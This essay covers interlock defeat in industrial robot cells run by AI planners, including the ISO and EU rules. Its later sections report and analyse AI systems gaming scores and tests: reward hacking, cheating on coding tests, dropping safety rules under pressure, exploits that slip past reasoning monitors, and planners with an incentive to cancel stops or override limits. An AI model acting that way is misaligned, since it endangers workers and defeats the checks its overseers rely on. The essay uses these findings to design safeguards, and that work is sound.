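The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has very little of its own on identifying tasks. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), it replaced six paragraphs of risk assessment guidance in the 2011 edition with a single requirement that the maker assess the robot's risks in accordance with ISO 12100:2010. The duty to identify tasks therefore comes from that standard.

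ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot cells, defines a "robot application" as a machine that includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot and its supporting equipment (ISO, 2025). The foreword lists this emphasis among the main changes. The definition suits AI-directed robots well because it makes clear that the same arm behind the same fence can be a different application if it does different work. Whether an instruction typed by an operator counts as a task program is less clear. If it does, the operator alters the application with every new instruction, and no integrator could assess each version.

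The standard also covers only misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. An integrator who knows that the robot will stack boxes can foresee someone reaching in to free a stuck box. If the customer later uses the robot to unpack returned goods, the integrator may have had no reason to consider how people would behave around the robot during that task.

ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak printing of the robot standard, lists the 2024 edition of ISO 14119 among its normative references, so at least some of ISO 14119's content forms part of the requirements. It also lists the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, which has provisions on the motivation for defeat. ISO 10218-2 has its own subclauses on operating modes, guards and the overriding of protective devices. An integrator should check how those subclauses cite ISO 14119 before assuming that all of its clause 8 applies.

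The requirements for operating modes are the same for every type of program. Only one mode may be active at a time, so an operator who puts the cell into setup mode should be able to rely on its slow, hand-controlled movement, even if the planner has an unfinished job.

### Robots that have to balance

Existing standards do not fully cover humanoid robots. MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, published the proposal for a new standard to fill this gap. According to the proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, although factories already use such machines.

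The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timetable, which points to completion in mid-2028. DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Germany.

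Even then, the new standard will cover only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration, where most questions about fences, doors and operating modes belong. A factory that puts a humanoid behind a fence today can use ISO 14119 for the door but has no type-C standard for the rest of the installation.

A conventional arm can hold its position with brakes when the power goes off, but a balancing robot may fall over, possibly onto the person who has just come through the door. A guard lock can prevent this by keeping the door shut until the robot has sat down. If sitting down and getting up again take 12 seconds each, every entry takes 24 seconds longer than with an arm that stops at once. Ten entries a shift would add four minutes, so the lock makes the door safer but also gives people more reason to defeat its interlock.

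### Four parties and one door

With a fixed program, the integrator knows most of what the rating requires. With a planner, four parties each know part of it:

| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm and its built-in safety functions | Where the door is and who uses it |
| Integrator | The fence, the door and the operating modes | What jobs operators will request later |
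| Model supplier | The planner and its updates | How much time each stop costs at the door |
| User | Instructions, materials and staffing | What the latest update has changed |

In its introduction, ISO 10218-2 describes safety as depending on cooperation among designers, manufacturers, suppliers, integrators and users, and notes that a user can take on any of the other roles. A company that supplies the AI model presumably counts as a supplier, but it may change the robot's behaviour every month, while most suppliers deliver a part once.

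Suppose an update makes the planner stop and signal for an operator whenever two boxes touch. The robot drops fewer boxes, so the model supplier reasonably considers the update an improvement. But operators now have to open the door 15 times a shift instead of four. The rating for jam clearing is out of date even though nobody has altered the door, and the integrator may not know about the update.

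The draft of ISO 12100 has a new subclause on remote software updates, though it mainly addresses more direct dangers. One of ISO's examples is an update that changes an interlock's expected state in automatic mode from locked to unlocked. Under the draft, someone would have to validate any update that can affect safety, inform the people affected before it starts, and revise the instructions for use.

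If a separate safety controller handles the door, an update to the planner may not affect the interlock's function, but it can still affect the incentive to defeat the interlock. A model supplier could argue from the first point that the update cannot affect safety. However, the draft already requires designers to consider this incentive when they estimate risk, so the broader reading seems better. Until the committee settles the text, the user could ask the supplier to agree by contract to announce each update, test it on recordings of earlier failures in the cell, and let the user postpone or reverse it.

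### When a change creates a new manufacturer

Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine becomes its legal manufacturer, except a non-professional who modifies a machine for their own use. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a larger assembly, the manufacturer's duties apply to that machine.

The definition has several conditions, and a change has to meet all of them:

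- Someone makes the change, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

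A software change can therefore be a substantial modification. Suppose the customer buys a planner from another company, and the robot starts reaching through the conveyor opening to fetch boxes. If the customer has to add a light curtain there and modify the safety controller, the customer becomes the manufacturer. If the builder had allowed for the planner from the start, the change would not count as substantial and the builder would remain responsible.

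A planner that only decides the order of the boxes, within the robot's existing limits, would probably not meet the last condition, even if it made boxes jam more often and gave operators a much stronger incentive to defeat the interlock. The legal test depends on what new protection the machine needs, so a company that repeats the incentive rating only after a substantial modification will miss many of the changes that affect this incentive.

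### The lawsuit against Figure AI

These rules assume that the company developing a robot wants its safeguards in place. Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, alleges otherwise in a lawsuit he filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

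Several of the allegations concern safeguards. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, the complaint alleges that the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons, without approval from the safety staff, and had no formal system for recording near misses. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, adds that the company dropped the certification of an emergency stop and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers. According to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*, Gruendel also claims that after the funding round closed, the company "gutted" a safety plan it had shown to investors.

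KMJournal reports that a Figure AI spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel's allegations were false and that the company had dismissed him for poor performance. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

The Figure AI case concerns a developer's decisions about its own robots, and removing a feature from a design is not defeat as ISO defines it. Even if every allegation were true, the case would not show that factory workers defeat the interlocks on AI-directed robots. The alleged motives, appearance and speed to market, are also not among the 11 benefits in the IFA matrix. The German survey of 2020 to 2022 makes it plausible that manufacturers' staff sometimes disable safeguards during commissioning, but it was too early to cover robots like these and provides no evidence about Figure AI.

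### Jam clearing rated again

In the robot cell, the builder's box guides worked because every box in a batch had the same width. With mixed sizes, the guides have to stay wide enough for the largest box, and smaller ones twist again. Suppose jams rise from 4 a shift to 10. After each stop, the planner takes 20 seconds to photograph the pallet and work out the stack again, in case somebody has moved something. Using the door now takes the operator 35 seconds.

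A few months later, the supplier releases an update that lets the robot free most twisted boxes itself, so the operator has to clear only two a shift. In hypothetical figures:

| | Jams cleared by a person per shift | Time added by the door | Saving from defeat per shift | Benefits | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the planner | 4 | 15 seconds | 1 minute | Faster +, easier + | Present |
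| With the planner | 10 | 35 seconds | About 6 minutes | Faster ++, easier + | Present |
| After the update | 2 | 35 seconds | About 1 minute | Faster +, easier + | Present |

The result is "present" in all three rows, so the change shows only in the time saved. With the planner, an operator who spent half an hour defeating the interlock would recover that time in the sixth shift instead of after 30 shifts. The builder could shorten the wait by letting the planner photograph the pallet while the operator shuts the door and presses reset.

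The update removes almost all of the extra incentive to defeat the interlock, but it makes a defeated interlock more dangerous. The robot used to stand still during a jam, but now it may reach for the twisted box at the same time as the operator. The user therefore has to repeat the risk assessment as well as the rating.

### When to repeat the assessment

Repeating the full rating after every update would soon become a formality, especially if updates arrive monthly. The following rule is the author's inference from the procedure and the example, and no standard contains it. The user should rate the affected tasks again:

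1. before an update or a new kind of job, if it gives people a new reason to enter, changes what they can do in an operating mode, or changes what happens after the door opens;
2. when the number of entries, or the time each one costs, rises or falls by half.

Both changes in the example would have met the first condition, because the planner added a wait after each stop and the update altered how the robot behaves during a jam. An update that only made the robot stack more neatly would not require a new rating. The second condition covers effects that nobody predicted and new uses that operators gradually find for the robot without any update.

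How long to count door openings depends on how much the count varies by chance. At four jams a shift, the user would expect 80 openings in 20 shifts, with a standard deviation of about nine if jams occur independently. Chance would almost certainly not explain a rise to 120. But 20 shifts is a long wait after an update, since an operator may defeat the interlock in the first week and leave it defeated. Over five shifts, the user would expect 20 openings, and chance alone would produce 30 or more about one time in 50. That false-alarm rate is acceptable for a check that takes an operator and a safety specialist perhaps an hour.

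A fall in door openings needs as much attention as a rise, because either a better planner or a defeated interlock can cause it. Comparing the openings with the box sensors' records can still show which is the cause, as long as the planner also records which jams the robot cleared by itself.

The user is best placed to run these checks because it has the records and the operators, but it can do little about the results on its own. If the cause is a slow restart, the integrator has to change the control system, and if the planner stops too often, only the model supplier can correct it.

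## Applying the procedure to the AI system that directs the robot

The planner in the robot cell cannot put a spare actuator in the door switch, but if the builder has connected it carelessly, one of its commands could raise a speed limit, change the operating mode or cancel a stop. The designer can therefore use the flowchart to ask whether the planner, as well as the operators, has an incentive to defeat the interlock.

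### What a planner could gain

Developers often train planners by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and the higher-scoring ones become more frequent. In service, the planner also follows instructions such as "finish this pallet by three o'clock". If a safeguard lowers the score or prevents the planner from completing the task, bypassing it raises the score or gets the task done, as it might for a worker in a hurry.

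Suppose the developer scores the planner only by the number of boxes the robot stacks, regardless of whether anyone is in the cell. An operator sweeps the cell for ten minutes each shift, and the open door stops the robot during that time. At eight seconds a box, the score would be 75 boxes higher per shift if the open door did not stop the robot.

None of this requires the planner to have feelings, and the IFA matrix doesn't consider feelings either. It rates only what a worker would gain. A planner can have an incentive to defeat an interlock in that sense, although ISO's word "motivation" suggests something more. Convenience and physical effort, two of the matrix's eleven benefits, do not apply to a planner. Speed, shorter travel and fewer interruptions count only if they raise the score or help to complete the instruction.

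### Where a planner differs from a worker

Fear of losing a hand may deter a worker from reaching past a defeated interlock. The planner has no comparable deterrent unless the developer makes harm to people lower its score. Fear restrains workers less than one might expect, though, since few feel at greater risk at a machine with a defeated interlock, according to DGUV.

A planner also has no bonus and no colleagues who tolerate tampering, but workplace culture can still affect it through the instructions people type. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether language models would keep to a rule when an employee pressed them to break it. Without a standing instruction to resist such pressure, every model's compliance fell towards zero when the employee appealed to urgency. With that instruction, the compliance of five models under urgency ranged from 25% to 100%. Adding a small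 fine lowered compliance in four of the five, perhaps because a fine makes breaking the rule something one can pay for. An operator who types that the lorry leaves in ten minutes may therefore change what the planner does.

The most useful difference is that the developer can change the planner's objective directly, by revising the score and retraining, whereas a machine builder cannot rewrite the customer's bonus scheme.

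On the other hand, making an interlock laborious to defeat does not protect it from software. Getting past the rivets on the cell door takes a worker half an hour, while a command takes milliseconds. Once a planner has learned a shortcut, every cell that runs the same model has it too.

### Evidence from rules under pressure and flawed scores

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) provides the closest match to a worker under time pressure. Jiang and Tang gave language models tasks such as planning a trip, then made the rules hard or impossible to keep. One user had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the rules forbade flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's score for keeping the safety rules fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. But three of the five models that ran without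 countermeasures succeeded less often under pressure, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rule-keeping score fell the most.

A related problem is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developer intended. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as skipping a required check. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. All 13 did so more often on harder versions of the tasks. These offered the same shortcuts, but the honest route typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Similarly, operators are more likely to bypass an interlock when the door is slow.

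Newer models still look for shortcuts. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every frontier model tried to obtain the answers to hard coding problems instead of working them out. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates of this behavior, because they depend on the task and the test setup. Rates from these software tests can't predict how often a planner in a factory would exploit a flaw.

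Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, did use a physical robot. They trained a robot's control model in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran it on a real Franka arm. During training, a second AI model called Robometer scored each attempt from camera images. Robometer often gave a high score for opening the wrong drawer. The real arm produced these results in 120 trials per row:

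| How the researchers scored the further training | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Actual completion of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With the flawed score, the success rate improved but the number of wrong drawers nearly tripled, which a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed. The repair was to score each attempt again on images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place.

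Training on the flawed score could have made the robot open the wrong drawer more often even if the score ranked the right drawer higher. Suppose 10% of attempts open the right drawer, 10% the wrong one and 80% neither, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. In the simplified model that Luo and colleagues use, training multiplies each outcome's frequency by an exponential of its score. With a factor of e^(2 × score), and after rescaling to 100%, the frequencies become about 26%, 22% and 52%. The robot now opens the wrong drawer more than twice as often as before, because doing so scores much higher than opening neither.

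The Franka arm opened the wrong drawer, which is very different from disabling a safeguard. None of these studies involved a physical robot defeating an interlock.

### The flowchart for a planner

Each step of the flowchart has a counterpart for the planner:

| Step | For a worker | For the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measures | Fasten the switch and actuator properly | Connect the door switch directly to the safety controller |
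| Look for an incentive | Fill in the IFA matrix | Compare scores with the safeguard on and off |
| Remove the incentive | Shorten the restart, add a setup mode | Allow the planner to finish another way, pause or ask for help without penalty |
| Make defeat harder | Code, hide and permanently fix the parts | Separate the safety controller, authenticate commands, block access to mode selection |

To rate the door for operators, the assessor has to ask them to imagine it gone. For the planner, the developer can actually remove the safeguard in a simulation, where nobody can get hurt, and see whether the score rises. In hypothetical figures:

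| Planner's task | Safeguard | Boxes per hour with it | Boxes per hour without it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack boxes with nobody in the cell | Door interlock | 450 | 450 | Low |
| Stack boxes in an hour when an operator sweeps for ten minutes | Door interlock | 375 | 450 | Present |
| Fetch boxes from beyond the robot's permitted area | Movement limit | 0 | 40 | High |

The last task is rated "high" because the planner cannot do it with the safeguard active, which is IFA's rule for workers too.

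There is some evidence that a rating of this kind can predict behaviour. Before training a robot to stack cubes, Luo and colleagues examined how the untrained system's attempts scored and predicted in which of three cube arrangements it would learn to stack the wrong cube. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where the researchers used it. The IFA matrix has not yet been tested in this way.

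The comparison covers only the tasks the developer thinks to simulate, and operators can invent new ones, but it is still more informative than watching whether the planner behaves well. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in simple grid puzzles with a visible score and a hidden safety score. In a puzzle that tested whether a model would avoid being interrupted, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored high on safety only because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect. A developer who saw only the result would have wrongly concluded that the model accepted interruption.

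### Permission to pause or ask for help

The setup mode gave the setter a permitted way to work beside the robot. Similarly, a planner needs a permitted response to an instruction it cannot carry out within the limits.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this idea on coding tasks that a model could pass only by violating its instructions. When the models could stop and flag the problem for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. On a simpler set of tasks, a strict prompt that told the model to stop if a test was wrong also cut GPT-5's rate, from 92% to 1%.

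In the robot cell, the developer also has to decide how to score a stop. Crediting the planner with the boxes the robot would have stacked in that time, at 7.5 a minute, would reward it for provoking stops when the work is slow. If a batch contains awkward boxes that take 12 seconds each, for example, working earns only five a minute. Leaving stopped time out of the score avoids most of this problem.

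If the planner can call an operator any number of times without lowering its score, it may call whenever a stack is slightly difficult, and an operator may have to go through the door each time. Removing the planner's incentive to defeat the interlock would then strengthen the operators' incentive to do so. The builder can let operators answer from the screen outside the fence, and the user can count the calls to catch an increase early.

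### Keeping the safeguard out of the planner's reach

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a widely used design in which a language model chooses the robot's actions and conventional controllers carry them out. Limits on force and workspace apply regardless of the instruction.

In the robot cell, the door switch sends its signal to the safety controller, which stops the robot without any input from the planner. The safety controller also checks the robot's speed and position. A person selects the operating mode with a key outside the fence, and the planner has no connection to the selector. The planner receives a copy of the door signal, which helps it plan around a stop, but it cannot change the original.

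The safety controller accepts new settings only from someone who proves their identity with a credential that the planner does not have. Like the coding of actuators, this authentication limits what can serve as a substitute. It is equally vulnerable to an uncontrolled spare, such as a password saved on the planner's computer.

Restricting access reduced cheating in software tests. When Thaman protected the grading system and limited which files the models could reach, among other measures, the rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8% compared with 83.2%). Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating to near zero by hiding the tests, but the models then did worse on legitimate tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance but left some ways to cheat. Monitoring is a useful addition, but Thaman found that some exploits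 would escape a monitor that relied on a model's written reasoning.

A builder can also add a gate that screens instructions before the planner acts on them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) reports that such a gate detected and prevented unsafe commands on a real robot. Those results were only qualitative, so they do not show how often the gate would miss an unsafe command. The gate could supplement a separate safety controller but should not replace it.

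### Software commands and the definition of defeat

ISO's definition of defeat covers acts done by hand or with readily available objects. A command from the planner is neither, so a builder could comply fully with clause 8 without ever considering such commands.

The EU's concept of foreseeable misuse does not fit either. In the Council of the EU's (2023) text of Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, as in the draft of ISO 12100, such misuse must result from human behaviour. If an AI planner cancels a stop, nobody has misused the machine. It is more natural to say that the control system has failed, which makes it harder for the maker to blame the user.

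### A robot at another machine's door

The definition of defeat fits better if the robot has hands. Suppose a humanoid robot loads the milling machine, and its developer scores it by parts finished per hour. If the robot pushes a spare actuator left on the bench into the door switch, the machine will run with its door open. ISO's wording does not limit defeat to actions by people, so this could count, although the examples of readily available objects, such as coins and keys, suggest that the committee had people in mind.

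A robot could come upon such a trick by accident. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulation in which a robot arm had to reach a series of targets. Keeping the arm in one region tampered with its score, as if it were holding down a button. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, but when a target lay in that region, a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered the trick.

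Some of the measures meant to keep workers from defeating interlocks need rethinking for such a robot. The robot may be able to reach a switch that is too high for a person, and it can hold a part in place for a whole shift without getting tired. Permanent fixing and high coding should work against both workers and the robot, provided the factory locks its spare actuators away. The robot also needs a legitimate way to open the door. It could send a request to the milling machine, which would stop the spindle and then release the door. If the developer doesn't count the waiting time in the robot's score, the robot gains nothing by avoiding the wait.

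The maker of the milling machine may not know about the robot. The Council of the EU's text requires a risk assessment to cover interactions between machines arranged and controlled as a single whole. So if the factory buys the robot five years after the milling machine, whoever combines them should assess what the robot could do to the door.

### EU rules on corruption and self-evolving behaviour

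The new Regulation deals with software more directly than ISO 14119 does. Three groups of requirements in the Council of the EU's text matter for a planner:

- **Corruption.** The maker must identify software and data that are critical to safety and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software.
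- **Control systems.** Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.
- **Self-evolving behaviour.** Besides keeping the machine within its defined task and movement space, the control system must allow people to correct the machine at all times. For safety systems based on software, it must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.

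The rules on corruption do not specify who or what must cause it, so they would seem to apply if a planner on the supplier's remote server overwrote the cell's speed limit, even without an attack on the system.

Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". Even if the term does not cover a planner that changes only through updates, the builder must still observe the ban on hazardous changes to settings, which applies to every control system.

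According to the European Parliament's summary, certification requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A planner that only decides which box to stack next performs no safety function. If the builder also lets it decide when the robot should slow down for a person, it may become a safety component. This gives the builder another reason to keep the planner separate from the safety controller.

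The rules for AI that does perform a safety function are incomplete. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the machinery Regulation in July 2026. The main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of the machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them, and Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and apply the brake. The delay matters much more for that forklift than for a robot cell in which a conventional safety controller stops the robot.

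A European standard on protection against corruption, EN 50742, is also in development. IBF Solutions reports that it reached its final draft in 2026.

### Why separation comes first

A builder who follows the flowchart for workers tries to remove their incentive to defeat the interlock before making defeat harder. With an AI planner, the builder should instead start by separating the safety controller from the planner. Separation does not slow down permitted work, whereas a lock or a hidden switch can.

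Incentive removal is also too unreliable to protect people by itself. Even with the option to stop and flag a problem, GPT-5 cheated on 9% of the impossible tasks. A planner that cheated at the same rate and received one impossible instruction per shift would try to get round a limit about once every 11 shifts, which would be an unacceptable failure rate for a door interlock.

Better scoring is still worth the effort, because a safety controller limits what the planner can do but not how often it reaches those limits. A planner that is rewarded for every extra box may keep driving the robot up to its speed limit until the safety controller stops it. If that happens 20 times a shift and each restart takes 35 seconds, the cell loses almost 12 minutes. The operators would then have their own reason to bypass the safety controller, and any with a key to the cabinet might be able to do so even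 though the planner can't.
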